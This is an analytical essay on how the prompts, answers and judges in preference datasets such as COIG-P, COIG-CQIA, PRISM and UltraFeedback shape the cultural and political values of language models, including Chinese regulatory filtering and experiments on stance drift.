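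Romanou and colleagues classified 34.4% of the questions as independent of region, such as those on physics. Another 18.8% depend on local laws or procedures, and 16.4% on culture or history. The remaining 30.4% might depend on local circumstances in less obvious ways, for example because business practices differ between countries.

These figures don't mean that exams elsewhere are more local than American ones, because Romanou and colleagues deliberately looked for licensing exams and for humanities and social science questions, which are likely to require local knowledge. They also classified whole exams rather than individual questions, so a question about supply and demand could count as regional because of the exam it came from. The two clearly local categories add up to 35%, about the same as the estimate for all of MMLU. The more important difference is that MMLU's local knowledge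 is mostly American, while that in *INCLUDE* comes from dozens of countries.

Using exams from many countries doesn't make the answers neutral. Romanou and colleagues note that a Greek and a Persian exam may present the same historical figure differently. A collection with both represents more countries, but each answer key still reflects the views of that country's examiners, which many of its citizens may not share.

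### Do mathematics and logic avoid the problem?

Developers who train mainly on mathematics problems could reasonably argue that this matters little for their data, because a proof is valid in every country. The evidence mostly supports them. Only 23 of 950 science, technology and mathematics questions in the MMLU sample were culturally sensitive, and Santelices and Wilson found Freedle's pattern only on the verbal part of the SAT.

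However, the MMLU count can miss cultural details in a problem's setting. The reviewers judged whether a correct answer required cultural knowledge, so they wouldn't have counted a word problem about baseball tickets priced in dollars if solving it took only arithmetic. A model trained on thousands of such problems might learn to assume dollars when a user doesn't mention a currency, although *Global MMLU* provides no evidence either way. Any such effect is probably minor compared with learning one country's law or political doctrine.

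Logic questions vary more in how much local knowledge they require. If all A are B and all B are C, then all A are C, wherever the candidate lives. But many reasoning tests ask which fact would most weaken an argument, for example, that a young man must be poor because he still lives with his parents. A candidate from a place where most unmarried adults live with their parents will immediately see the flaw, while someone from a place where few do may find the argument fairly convincing. The keyed answer can still be defensible, but candidates need some knowledge of ordinary life to reach it, and that knowledge differs between societies.

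The reply is right about pure mathematics, but not about exam collections in general. A developer who wants a model to know law, history and ethics as well as algebra will need humanities questions. About two-thirds of the humanities questions in MMLU depend on a particular place or culture, most often the United States.

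## Whose preferences are recorded in a Chinese dataset built from both sources?

*COIG-P*, the source of several earlier examples, mixes forum questions with questions from China's civil service exam. Its builders, many of them from the nonprofit research community Multimodal Art Projection, wanted to align models with human values in Chinese. They released about a million preference pairs in April 2025. The paper they published in March 2026 describes some of the steps differently.

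Chinese forum users and test writers supplied only the questions, so they contributed to the dataset only through their choice of subjects. Language models wrote every answer and assigned every label.

### The questions

The forum questions come from Zhihu, Baidu Tieba and Baidu Zhidao, a general question-and-answer site. The exam questions come from the Administrative Aptitude Test, which covers arithmetic and reasoning as well as Chinese law and politics. The builders also took prompts from open datasets, many of which they had to translate, so a prompt may have started out in English. The open datasets include HotpotQA, whose questions draw on English Wikipedia articles, and several collections of fictional characters for role-play.

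The builders count prompts by subject but not by source, so we can't tell how many came from Zhihu and how many from the exam. If all the exam questions were under logic and mathematics, they would make up at most 39% of the prompts and 21% of the pairs. But exam questions on law or history could also be under chat.

| Subject | Prompts | Share of prompts | Pairs | Share of pairs | Pairs per prompt |
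|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 37,323 | 40.2% | 702,398 | 69.8% | 18.8 |
| Mathematics | 27,259 | 29.4% | 155,872 | 15.5% | 5.7 |
| Logic | 8,816 | 9.5% | 54,617 | 5.4% | 6.2 |
| Code | 7,774 | 8.4% | 40,213 | 4.0% | 5.2 |
| Continuing a story | 6,682 | 7.2% | 34,483 | 3.4% | 5.2 |
| Role-play | 4,930 | 5.3% | 19,363 | 1.9% | 3.9 |
| All | 92,784 | 100% | 1,006,946 | 100% | 10.9 |

Chat supplies 40% of the prompts but 70% of the pairs. A developer who trains on every pair once gives each chat prompt more than three times the weight of a mathematics prompt. The builders attribute the difference to chat questions being simpler. That could be right, because they dropped low-scoring answers before forming pairs, and simpler questions would leave more answers to pair. Fifteen surviving answers can form 105 pairs, while eight can form only 28. Chat's 70% share would then be a by-product of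 how many answers passed rather than a deliberate choice.

The counts are poor evidence of what users ask, because the builders chose what to collect. The first version of *COIG-P* nevertheless takes them as a sign that people mostly use chatbots for casual conversation and mathematics.

They also removed near-duplicates. Whenever a program rated two prompts as more than 0.85 similar in meaning, they deleted one at random. This prevents repetition, but it also removes evidence of how common a question is. If thousands of people ask how siblings should share the care of a parent, the dataset may include that question once, as it would a question that only one person asked.

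Next, Alibaba's model Qwen2-72B scored the prompts, and the builders discarded those with low scores. In the April 2025 account, the criterion was whether a prompt resembled something "a typical user might ask", with a pass mark of 5. In the published account, the criteria were harmlessness, helpfulness and accuracy, with a pass mark of 6. Both accounts end with 92,784 prompts, so they probably describe the same filter.

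In both accounts, a model decided which questions belonged. The builders don't define a typical user or report how many prompts the model rejected. A pig farmer's question in dialect might look odd to a model even if many farmers ask something similar. Such a filter could reduce coverage of the groups who write least on the web, but finding out whether this one did would require a sample of the discarded prompts.

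One of the sample prompts under chat asks about the difference, "in law", between a contract of pending effect and a voidable contract. Contracts of pending effect are a category in Chinese law that includes, for example, some contracts that minors sign, which become valid only if a guardian approves them. English law also has voidable contracts but doesn't use the other category in the same way. The writer didn't name a country and probably didn't need to, because Chinese readers would assume Chinese law.

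One of the two answers adds that the rules differ between jurisdictions. The answers also differ in structure and wording, so the label doesn't show whether the judge valued that warning. The question could have come from a law student on Baidu Zhidao or from exam material, and there is no way to check without a record of each prompt's source.

### The answers and the labels

Fifteen models, ten Chinese and five American, answered each prompt. Eight of them also served as judges, three American (Claude 3.5, GPT-4o and GPT-4 Turbo) and five Chinese (DeepSeek-V2, Doubao-Pro, GLM-4, Moonshot and Qwen2-72B).

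According to the published paper, *COIG-P* used one judge model, drawn at random from eight, for each prompt. Each label is therefore one model's opinion, not a combined judgment of all eight. If every judge was equally likely, American models judged about three-eighths of the prompts, and OpenAI's two models judged a quarter.

The builders' own test set, made from the same data, shows how much the draw can matter. GPT-4o agreed with the labels on 91% of the 81 story pairs, and Claude on 70%, so the two models must have disagreed with each other on at least 21% of these pairs, unless the scoring counted ties as errors. On code, they agreed with 98% and 92% of the labels, which puts the minimum disagreement at 6%. The draw probably has the largest effect on tasks that are judged mainly by taste.

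The judges scored answers out of 10, with separate instructions for each subject. For chat, they had to check harmlessness first and give a score of 1 to any answer with harmful, toxic or illegal content. Helpfulness came next, then correctness and completeness. The instructions are in Chinese, but they don't mention Chinese culture or a Chinese reader, or specify which country's law determines what is illegal. Advice on how to bet on a football match online is lawful in Britain and mostly unlawful in mainland China, so the score may depend on which country's law the judge applies.

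Judges also had to decide when harmful content is only fiction. In one role-play prompt, the model has to play Ghost, a criminal planning a bank robbery who wants to prevent betrayal. The chosen answer recommends background checks, psychological control and keeping information from team members. The role-play instructions prescribe a score of 1 for illegal content, so the judge evidently treated the plan as part of the story, as many people, but not all, would.

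The rule about harmlessness may have had little effect on the labels. According to the published account, the builders dropped every answer with a score below 5 before forming pairs. If they and the judges followed the rules consistently, no harmful answer could appear in the dataset, even as the rejected one, so training on the pairs would neither reward nor penalize harmful answers. The rules may not have been followed consistently, though. In the sample about a test with 29 questions, the rejected answer gives a result of 16 instead of 3, and the instructions for logic prescribe a 1 or 2, below the cutoff, for answers with clear errors in reasoning and a false conclusion.

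From the remaining answers, the builders kept pairs with scores at least 2 points apart. To choose this gap, they formed pairs from 1,000 prompts, trained a model on the pairs that met each of several minimum gaps, and tested the results on AlignBench, a set of Chinese tasks. A gap of 2 gave the best results. GPT-4o influenced the dataset as a writer and a judge. It also scored the AlignBench answers, so it influenced which pairs with close scores were excluded.

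People checked only 240 of the million pairs, 40 from each subject. The paper's first version mentions two postgraduate reviewers, and the published version mentions three, all familiar with language technology. They checked whether the chosen answer was correct and better matched human preferences, and accepted 90.83% of the pairs. They accepted 38 of the 40 chat pairs (95%), but with a sample that small, the true rate for chat could plausibly be from 83% to 99%.

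The students apparently knew which answer was marked as chosen, so this check doesn't quite test whether the labels predict people's choices. Agreeing with a label is easier than picking the better answer without seeing it. The students were also judging what people in general prefer, and a few postgraduates in computing may not know the preferences of people such as retired farmers in Gansu. The 90.83% figure is good evidence that most labels aren't absurd, but only weak evidence of what any particular group prefers.

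The test set has a similar limit. Three postgraduates, each covering two subjects, picked its 1,040 pairs, so one person decided which pairs in each subject had a sensible label. The postgraduates left out prompts on sensitive topics such as sex and politics. A reward model could therefore score very well on this test whatever political preferences it had learned.

### What happens to forum answers

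An older dataset uses what people on Chinese forums actually wrote. Liang, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *COIG-CQIA*, collected questions with one answer each for supervised fine-tuning. Their sources include Zhihu and other social sites, encyclopedias, and exams for schools, universities and law students. For Zhihu, they report how many answers survived each stage of filtering:

| Filter | Who or what decides | Answers left | Removed at this stage |
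|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 10 million | – |
| More than 50 upvotes | Zhihu voters | 2 million | 80% |
| No sensitive or harmful keywords | A list of words | 100,000 | 95% |
| Score above 8 out of 10 | GPT-4 | about 8,000 | 92% |
| Final review | Human reviewers | 5,600 | 30% |

About one Zhihu answer in 1,800 survived the filtering. Voters approved 2 million answers, but later filters removed more than 99.7% of those, so the highly upvoted answers in the dataset don't simply reflect the voters' taste.

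The keyword filter removed 1.9 million answers, 95% of those the voters had passed. Such a filter selects by subject more than by opinion. If a word for a protest is on the list, the filter removes answers that condemn the protest as well as those that support it. The list must have contained some fairly common words to remove so many answers, or the builders applied other rules at the same time. For most sources, they also removed advertisements, posts that relied on images, and texts of the wrong length, so the 95% may overstate the effect of the keywords.

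GPT-4 then rejected 92% of what was left, a much larger share than the human reviewers rejected afterwards. The reviewers looked for usefulness, professionalism, logic, detail, objectivity and harmlessness, and the builders describe GPT-4's criteria as consistent with these. A funny or openly partisan answer may get many upvotes on Zhihu and still fail on objectivity.

The upvote rule favors answers to popular questions because the threshold of 50 is the same for every question. The best answer to an obscure question fails, while several mediocre answers to a famous one may pass. Stanford's Reddit dataset instead compares answers to the same post, although it also starts from popular posts.

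The table of sources in Liang and colleagues' paper lists 8,837 examples from Zhihu, not 5,600. Its rows add up to 49,223, but the stated total is 45,173. If 5,600 replaces 8,837, the sum is 45,986, much closer to the stated total, so the smaller number is probably more accurate. The larger one may count answers before human review.

### What Chinese law requires of training data

Developers in China have legal reasons to filter heavily. The Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services took effect in August 2023 and apply to services offered to the public in mainland China. Providers must uphold "core socialist values" and may not generate prohibited content, such as content that incites people to subvert state power.

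The measures also require providers to obtain data lawfully and take steps to make it more accurate, objective and diverse. If people label the data, the provider has to write clear instructions, train the labelers and check samples of their work. A preference dataset for a public Chinese chatbot therefore reflects the labelers' judgment within limits that the state sets.

Under a technical document from February 2024, which became the basis for a national standard in 2025, developers should not collect data from a source if more than 5% of its content is illegal or harmful. They also need a list of at least 10,000 keywords. Violations of core socialist values come first in the document's catalog of risks, ahead of discrimination and commercial offenses.

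The measures exempt research that doesn't serve the public, so they probably didn't bind the makers of these open datasets directly. There is no evidence that the Zhihu keyword filter was a response to the measures. But a company that wants to use the data in a public chatbot has to screen it, so data that has already been screened is more useful to the company. A political opinion on Zhihu may have to pass the site's own moderation, the dataset builder's keyword filter and the company's checks before it reaches a model.

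The diversity requirement has the opposite effect on paper, but a provider could meet it by including more regions, dialects and age groups without adding more political opinions.

### Values from textbooks and rules

Some Chinese researchers have deliberately tried to put values into training data. In 2023, several researchers who later worked on the two newer datasets helped build the original COIG, a supervised fine-tuning collection. In *Chinese Open Instruction Generalist*, Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2023) argue that translating English datasets about values isn't enough. Their example is that people in English-speaking Western countries often encourage young adults to move out, while many Chinese-speaking communities accept or encourage living with one's family. If a translated pair marked moving out as the better advice, many Chinese readers might want to reverse the label.

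That example is plausible, but Zhang and colleagues don't support it with a survey. They also contrast a Chinese preference for self-sacrifice with a Western one for self-expression. Such generalizations reveal little about how much people in China disagree. A student in Shanghai and her grandmother, for example, may well give different advice about moving out.

To represent values that Chinese speakers share, the researchers picked 50 examples from Chinese textbooks and exams on ethics. A language model then wrote more examples modeled on these, for a total of about 3,000, or 60 for every original. Picking the 50 gave the researchers a lot of influence, since replacing a single one could change dozens of examples.

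The researchers chose examples that presented values widely accepted across the Chinese-speaking world, contained no political propaganda, religious beliefs or disputed claims, and did more than explain a proverb. They preferred ethics textbooks because they expected these to reflect common ground among China's many ethnic groups. But the government approves school textbooks, and the politics textbooks that Cantoni and colleagues studied were openly meant to change students' views. The researchers selecting examples therefore had to judge for themselves what counted as ethics and what counted as propaganda.

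The rule against disputed claims also limits what a model can learn from the examples. It can learn that children should respect their parents, which few people anywhere would deny, but not whether respect requires lending money to a brother who never repaid his last loan, because Chinese families disagree about that. The model's answers to such questions depend on its other training.

For values specific to mainland China, they collected another 19,470 examples, mainly with web crawlers, so that the text would reflect local views in their original form. This set is more than six times the size of the shared one. They also recommend gathering value data from forums and then removing harmful content, citing the Stanford researchers' work with Reddit as an example. Two years later, *COIG-P* took questions from forums but used models to answer them and judge the answers, partly because human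 annotation is expensive and inconsistent.

*C-VARC* (2025), a newer collection, makes its values explicit. It contains 257,609 short rules of behavior, organized under 3 broad headings, 12 values and 50 narrower values. Researchers can combine these rules, including ones that conflict, to produce new test questions or training data. The state's official list of core socialist values also has 12 values on three levels (nation, society and individual). The framework appears to follow that list, since the numbers match. If it does, the rules start from the government's account of Chinese values. A survey of the population might produce a different list, or a different ranking of the same values.

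Rules are easier to challenge than votes because a critic can read a rule, object to it and remove it, while a preference label comes without a reason to dispute. But a rule yields a preference pair only when someone applies it to two answers, and if a language model does this, the model's judgment enters the data again.

### Forum data, exam data and test scores

Liang and colleagues trained a separate copy of each model on each of their sources. The first two columns below show scores given by GPT-4o on tasks such as writing, summarizing and answering questions. The last column shows results on SafetyBench, which consists of multiple-choice questions about safety.

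| Training data | Qwen2-7B | LLaMA-2-13B | Yi-6B on SafetyBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53.7 | 6.9 | Not reported |
| Ruozhiba | 83.5 | 42.7 | 81.3 |
| Value examples from COIG | 72.8 | 39.9 | 79.1 |
| Zhihu | 63.7 | 26.5 | 75.8 |
| Exams | 62.9 | 38.0 | 77.6 |
| All sources | 68.7 | 41.9 | 81.7 |

The single source that performed best is Ruozhiba, a Baidu Tieba board for jokes built on wordplay and faulty logic. A typical joke might ask, "Why didn't my parents invite me to their wedding?" Liang and colleagues took the titles of the 500 most upvoted threads as prompts and kept 240. They suggest that the traps in these questions help a model reason and understand Chinese better.

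The answers are a more likely explanation. For Ruozhiba, human reviewers identified the trap in each question and then prompted GPT-4 until it answered correctly. Zhihu's answers came from its users. Since GPT-4o judged the results, a model that had learned to write like GPT-4 may have had an advantage. Language models used as judges tend to favor answers that resemble their own, a risk that COIG-P also acknowledges. 240 examples are probably enough to teach a model a style, though too few to teach it much about the world.

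The SafetyBench results are harder to explain this way, because multiple-choice questions don't need a judge, and the model trained on Ruozhiba also scored higher than those trained on Zhihu or the exams. But GPT-4's answers may have made the model more careful in general, so its score could still reflect who wrote the answers. A fair comparison would need GPT-4's answers to Zhihu questions, or forum users' serious answers to Ruozhiba's jokes. Yi-6B's score before this training is also missing, so we can't tell whether the Zhihu data made it less safe or improved it less.

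Whether forum or exam data works better depends on the model. On average, the two score almost the same with Qwen2-7B, but exam data leads by 11.5 points with LLaMA-2-13B, which had been trained on much less Chinese. Results also vary widely by task. With Qwen2-7B, exam training scored 72.2 on questions with a definite answer, compared with 36.1 for Zhihu training, but Zhihu training led in mathematics by 77.6 to 49.5.

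The gap in mathematics may be due to transcription. The school exams in this dataset come mainly from the original COIG, whose annotators included very few questions on mathematics, physics or chemistry because the symbols were hard to transcribe. The remaining questions were mostly on Chinese, English, politics, history, geography and biology. This tilted the collection toward the humanities, where answers are most likely to depend on the country.

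COIG-P compares several Chinese preference datasets by using each to train the same 7-billion-parameter model with DPO and testing the result on AlignBench, again with GPT-4o as the judge. Training on about 3,000 pairs based on Zhihu votes lowered the model's score from 4.96 to 4.75 out of 10. Most of the loss was in reasoning, while the score for understanding Chinese rose from 4.98 to 5.21. The vote dataset was more than 300 times smaller than COIG-P, so the experiment doesn't show that votes are worse labels than the scores of model judges.

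COIG-P's result for this model is 5.37 in the main table but 5.47 in two others. The 5.47 is almost certainly a copying error, because all eleven figures in its row match a different model's row. Using 5.37 reduces the gain from 0.51 to 0.41 points and changes the comparison between subjects. Training on story continuations alone gave 5.29, only 0.08 below the full dataset. Training on chat alone gave 4.97, practically the same as no training, even though chat makes up 70% of the pairs.

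These scores don't measure values. AlignBench covers mathematics, reasoning, writing, role-play and professional knowledge, and a model can do well on all of them whether it tells a 25-year-old to move out or to stay with his parents. In the same comparison, training on CValues, a Chinese dataset about safe and responsible answers, lowered the score the most, to 3.54. That training may have changed the model's values as the dataset's builders intended, but AlignBench would still have shown only the loss of skill.

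## Do the prompts matter if someone else judges the answers?

Language models wrote and judged all the answers in *COIG-P*, but the people who supplied the questions may still influence what a model learns from the dataset, because it only covers preferences on subjects they asked about.

### Two views of a prompt

On one view, a dataset's values come from its labels, and the prompts only give the judge something to respond to. Cui and colleagues, who built UltraFeedback with GPT-4 as the judge, write that at sufficient scale "preference data reflects the intrinsic values of the annotators". A judge who values frankness will presumably reward it whether the question is about a recipe or a divorce. If so, we can find out whose values a dataset encodes by checking who judged the answers, and can mostly ignore who asked the questions.

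The other view is that prompts determine which disagreements reach a judge. OpenAI's researchers took a version of it in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022). They said they were aligning InstructGPT to the preferences of the hired labelers, of the researchers themselves, who wrote the labeling instructions, and of the customers whose requests became prompts. The customers didn't label the training data, but the researchers thought their requests still "implicitly" aligned the model to what customers found valuable.

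InstructGPT was unusual in separating the writing of prompts from the judging of answers. According to *Decoding Alignment* (2025), a survey of how developers set values for their models, the annotators in most early projects did both. The data therefore reflects both their choice of subjects and their taste in answers, and the two effects are hard to tell apart.

### Cooking and elder care

Suppose two groups of judges, X and Y, have the same taste in cooking advice but disagree about caring for elderly parents. Someone asks what to do about a father who can no longer live alone. One answer recommends a good care home, and the other recommends that he move in with one of his children. The care home answer appeals to 80% of X but only 30% of Y.

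A developer who collects only cooking questions gets the same labels from either group, apart from chance. More generally, if each pair has one label from a randomly chosen judge, replacing X with Y changes roughly this share of the labels:

change = Σ q_t × |p_X,t − p_Y,t|

Here q_t is the share of pairs on subject t, and p_X,t and p_Y,t are the shares of each group that prefer the first answer. If all the pairs are about cooking, the change in labels is zero. If 2% are about elder care, where the groups differ by 0.5, the change is 0.02 × 0.5, or 1% of the labels. If 40% are, it is 20%. The effect is the product of q, which the prompts determine, and the size of the disagreement, which the judges determine.

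A model trained only on the cooking labels will still answer a question about the father. Its advice will depend on its pretraining data, any supervised fine-tuning, and how it generalizes from cooking. But if X's and Y's labels were identical, the two training sets would be the same, so generalization can't recover a difference between X and Y.

The judges can matter even here only if the groups also differ slightly on cooking. Y might be a little fonder of answers that defer to a grandmother's method, and the model might extend this deference to other family matters. One way to test this is to train one model on cooking labels from X and another on cooking labels from Y, then ask both about the father. The two models should give different advice if labels carry values regardless of the subject, but almost the same advice if prompts determine which disagreements affect the model.

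### Do different people ask different things?

The best evidence comes from *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, for which Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues recruited 1,500 people born in 75 countries. Most of them then held a total of 8,011 conversations with 21 models in late 2023. Up to four models answered each opening prompt, and the participant rated every answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The researchers asked each participant for six conversations: two about anything, two about something important to the participant, and two about something controversial in their community or country.

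A program sorted 70% of the opening prompts into 22 topics. The researchers then estimated how gender, age, region of birth, ethnicity and religion affected the chance of raising each topic, holding the type of conversation constant. Of these estimates, 11% were significant at a level where chance alone would produce about 1%. Women and nonbinary people asked about gender and LGBTQ+ issues more often than men did. Older people asked more about elections and travel than younger people did. Black participants asked about climate change less often than White participants did. Americans asked about abortion more than people from any other region.

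The choice of askers does affect coverage, but people from different backgrounds also raised many of the same subjects. In 84% of the small clusters of similar prompts, the prompt writers were at least as mixed as a random draw would be. In one cluster, seven religious and seven nonreligious people asked "Does God exist?" Kirk and colleagues found that individuals' ratings still differed even when they had asked practically the same thing.

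The instructions affected more topics than identity did. The prevalence of every topic except climate change varied significantly with the type of conversation. A dataset builder who wants more contested questions may therefore do better to ask for them than to recruit different people. SHP's makers steered away from contested questions when they looked for subreddits with some objectivity.

Model rankings also depended on the topic and the participants. Zephyr-7B, a small open model, did well in conversations about controversial topics but not in those where any topic was allowed, while Claude 2 showed the opposite pattern. Google's PaLM 2 ranked four places lower among Americans than it did overall, and Mistral 7B ranked seven places higher among Africans. These regional differences are less certain than they look, because even random samples of 100 participants produced noticeably different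 rankings. Participants also rated answers to their own questions, so a regional ranking reflects both what they asked and how they judged the answers.

The researchers also used the average ratings from a sample of participants to pick one model for everybody, then checked how well it suited others. The model picked by 100 American men tended to serve Americans worse than the one picked by 100 people from a representative sample. The choice of 100 White Americans was slightly better than the representative sample's for the population as a whole, but worse for people who weren't White. Even the most popular model was the top choice only 45% of the times it appeared, usually against three others.

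This shows that the choice of judges matters when a developer selects among finished models, but not how much the judges' labels would change a model in training. Because all the participants spoke English and they were disproportionately White, Western and educated, PRISM may understate how much people differ in their questions and judgments.

### The same judge with different prompts

UltraFeedback allows a more direct test, because GPT-4 judged every answer while the prompts came from six sources. For each of the 63,967 prompts, four models drawn at random from a pool of 17 wrote the answers. Ivison and colleagues trained a separate copy of their model on the pairs from each source. Before this training, the model averaged 56.8 on their benchmarks.

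| Source | What the prompts are | Number of prompts | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | Questions that invite common misconceptions | 811 | 56.7 |
| FalseQA | Questions with a false premise | 2,339 | 57.8 |
| UltraChat | Conversations written by a language model | 9,929 | 58.6 |
| Evol-Instruct | Instructions that a language model made harder | 10,000 | 58.1 |
| ShareGPT | Conversations that ChatGPT users shared | 19,948 | 57.9 |
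| FLAN | Language tasks and exam questions | 20,939 | 58.9 |

The researchers conclude that the choice of prompts matters, while the strength of the models that wrote the answers makes little difference. The table supports this only weakly, because the largest source has 26 times as many prompts as the smallest. The two sources with about 10,000 prompts differ by half a point, and the two with about 20,000 differ by one point. When the researchers split UltraFeedback by the strength of the answering models, with 10,000 prompts in each part, the scores ranged from 57.3 to 58.1. With equal numbers of prompts, the choice of prompts and the strength of the answering models had similarly small effects.

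Scores for individual skills changed more than the average score did. ShareGPT prompts gave the best score for following instructions but lowered the safety score from 91.8 to 87.5, while FLAN prompts barely affected safety. Including prompts on a subject didn't guarantee a better score on it. Training on TruthfulQA prompts slightly lowered the truthfulness score, from 56.6 to 55.7, even though TruthfulQA is the test used to measure it.

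Training on nearly all of UltraFeedback raised the average to 61.0. In the same comparison, SHP-2, a larger version of SHP with votes from both Reddit and Stack Exchange, reached 56.9, and a dataset of Stack Exchange votes alone reached 57.8. Dataset size doesn't explain UltraFeedback's lead, since it had only about 61,000 pairs and the vote datasets had 500,000 each. Cutting the Stack Exchange data to the same size as UltraFeedback lowered its result to 56.7. But UltraFeedback differs from the vote datasets in its prompts, answers and judges, so its lead can't be credited to any one of them.

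PPO let Ivison and colleagues keep the reward model fixed and change only the prompts used in PPO training. With a large reward model and prompts from a collection of school mathematics problems, accuracy on similar problems rose from 46% to 62%. Adding mathematics and code prompts to a general mixture lowered the overall average by 0.3 to 0.7 points with each of four reward models. When they repeated this with a newer starting model, Llama 3, the average fell from 65.8 to 58.9, with the largest drop in reasoning, from 60.8 to 40.6. That was a single run, so it may be weak evidence about prompts in general, but the reward model was the same in both cases.

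These experiments date from 2024 and used models much weaker than today's, but more recent work also finds that the choice of prompts affects skill, sometimes in unexpected ways. *Olmo 3* (2025), the report on a fully open model, describes varying the share of prompts from each subject while keeping the total fixed, and finds that adding more code prompts made the model worse at code. The developers also limited prompts from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots, to 35% of the mixture. In a footnote, they explain that anyone who had read WildChat prompts for a month would do the same. Their reaction to reading these prompts therefore helped determine how many real users' questions the model trained on.

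*On the Role of Preference Variance in Preference Optimization* (2025) links how much a prompt teaches to how much its possible answers differ in quality. The researchers used a reward model to compare many pairs of answers to each prompt and measured how much the strength of preference varied. The measure ranges from 0, when all the answers score equally well, to 0.25. Training on the half of the prompts with the most variation gave better chat scores than training on the other half.

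All of these results concern skill. A model could gain four points on such benchmarks without changing its advice about the father at all.

### When a model's stance changes

Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Value Drifts*, instead measured opinions repeatedly during training. They took 550 questions from PRISM, 50 on each of 11 topics such as immigration and abortion. The model answered every question five times, and GPT-4o estimated the probability that each answer supported, opposed or was neutral on the topic. Averaging these estimates gives the model's stance on a topic, for example 30% support, 20% oppose and 50% neutral.

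They defined two measures of change:

drift magnitude = probability of a stance after training − probability before

drift time = training steps until the stance gets close to its peak or low point / all training steps

If support rises from 30% to 45%, the drift magnitude is 0.15. If support gets close to its peak after 200 of 1,000 steps, the drift time is 0.2.

The experiments used two Llama 3 and two Qwen 3 models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. Supervised fine-tuning changed their stances quickly. When the smallest Llama model trained on WildChat, the probability of a neutral answer on immigration rose by 38 percentage points, with most of that change happening within 9% of the training. With Alpaca, a collection of machine-written tasks, neutrality rose by 1 point and support by 15. Bhatia and colleagues suggest that WildChat made models more neutral because its answers come from GPT-3.5,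 which often declined to take sides. Since the two datasets differ in both prompts and answers, the comparison can't show how much the prompts contributed.

The researchers then did preference training with either UltraFeedback or the comparisons by Anthropic's annotators. They tried PPO, DPO and SimPO, a simpler relative of DPO that doesn't compare the model with its starting point. The table shows how many percentage points UltraFeedback added to or took from the probability of a supportive answer, for the Llama model that had already trained on WildChat.

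| Topic | PPO | DPO | SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abortion | +5 | +7 | +11 |
| Immigration | +11 | +2 | +18 |
| Climate change | +20 | +1 | +27 |

Bhatia and colleagues describe these changes as minimal and conclude that supervised fine-tuning largely sets a model's values. "Minimal" fits the abortion results, but a 27-point rise is more than two-thirds of the 38-point change from WildChat. DPO's small effect on support is also slightly misleading, because DPO lowered neutrality by 10 to 13 points on all three topics and raised opposition. Supervised fine-tuning probably had a larger effect in these experiments, but the effect of preference training wasn't negligible.

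The researchers suggest that the effect is weaker because the chosen and rejected answers in standard datasets usually take the same stance and differ only in style or tone. They tested this with 9,453 prompts from the two preference datasets. For each prompt, a language model wrote one answer in favor of a position and one against. One version of the new dataset labeled the supportive answers as chosen, and the other reversed the labels.

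Both versions used the same prompts and answers, so any difference between the trained models must come from the labels. With DPO, labels in favor of immigration raised the smallest Llama model's support by 53 points, while the reversed labels moved it partway toward opposition. Labels can therefore change a model's stance substantially when the prompts raise a contested subject and the answers take different sides.

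The training method matters too. With PPO, support for immigration did not change under one set of labels and fell by 2 points under the other, probably because PPO penalizes the model for moving away from its starting point. A weaker penalty allowed more change. SimPO raised support by 15 points when the labels favored immigration, far less than DPO did. Two developers could therefore use the same prompts, answers and judges and still produce models that take different positions on immigration.

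The measure of stance is coarse, treating economic and cultural opposition to immigration as the same. Here, too, the people who supplied the questions determined what the researchers could learn, because the topics come from PRISM's English-speaking participants. Bhatia and colleagues acknowledge that these topics probably miss issues that matter to other populations, such as indigenous land rights.

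### Answers that leave nothing to disagree about

A question about elder care isn't enough if both answers recommend that the father move in with his children. Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What's In My Human Feedback?*, make this precise by splitting the probability of a preference pair into three factors:

P(prompt) × P(answers | prompt) × P(label | prompt, answers)

The judges control only the third factor. The researchers use "measurable" preferences to mean the ways in which a dataset's paired answers differ, and "expressed" preferences to mean the differences that predict the labels.

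They found that datasets with similar prompts can differ greatly in what they measure. PRISM and a newer dataset, Community Alignment, both asked people to talk to a model about their values. PRISM's answers came from many different models, and on topics like abortion and religion they differed mainly in whether the model gave substantive information or declined to. For Community Alignment, a single model wrote four answers and was instructed to make them reflect diverse values. Those answers differed more in content, such as whether they mentioned the environment or social justice. If the prompt about the father had been in PRISM, the labels for it might mostly have recorded whether people like a model that gives a real answer.

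Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2026) surveyed 15,000 people in five countries for *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, the paper that introduced Community Alignment. Respondents' preferences varied substantially more than the answers of 21 leading models. The usual ways of collecting preference data produced candidate answers that were too alike to capture people's differences on two of the main dimensions along which values vary around the world, so recruiting more varied judges would not have solved the problem.

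Even when answers differ in values, judges may respond to something else. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026) compares what people said they wanted from an AI with how they rated its answers. Length, formatting and refusal language were at least as strongly associated with the ratings as text-based measures of the qualities people said they cared about. So a label in favor of the care home might only mean that the answer favoring it was longer or better laid out.

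### Can labels on neutral subjects carry opinions?

A small, informal experiment came close to the cooking test. Researchers took PRISM's open-topic conversations, leaving out those about values or controversies, and made about 600 preference pairs each from American, British, Chilean and Mexican participants. They trained a separate copy of a model on each country's pairs with DPO, then compared the models' answers to questions from international opinion surveys with those of people in the four countries.

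On a similarity scale from 0 to 1, the American and British models scored about 0.02 higher with their own country's opinions than with those of the other three countries on average. The Chilean model scored 0.03 lower with its own country's opinions, and the Mexican model 0.02 lower. None of these differences was statistically reliable. All four models were closest to American and British opinion, which suggests that they had mostly kept the opinions they started with. The training did slightly affect style. The American model used more colons and the British one more question marks, but a program used to tell their writing apart was right about 53% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

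This result is consistent with the idea that neutral prompts keep the judges' opinions out of the model, but it is weak evidence. The model had only half a billion parameters, and 600 pairs may have been too few to change its opinions, whatever the prompts were about. A gap of 2 points on PRISM's 100-point scale was enough to form a pair, so some labels may have been close to random. The researchers didn't train a comparison model on the controversial conversations, which would have shown whether their method could detect a change in opinions. The participants also wrote their own prompts, so the four training sets differed in their prompts as well as their judges.

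Training on value-laden pairs does produce differences between countries. *PLURAL* (2026) generated preference pairs from people's answers to a value survey and trained a separate copy of a larger model for each country. On 900 dilemmas based on a different account of cultural values, training brought the copies closer to their target countries' profiles, reducing the average error by up to 27.7% compared with strong alternatives. The contrast with the neutral conversations is suggestive, but the two experiments also differ in model size, the source of the pairs and the test.

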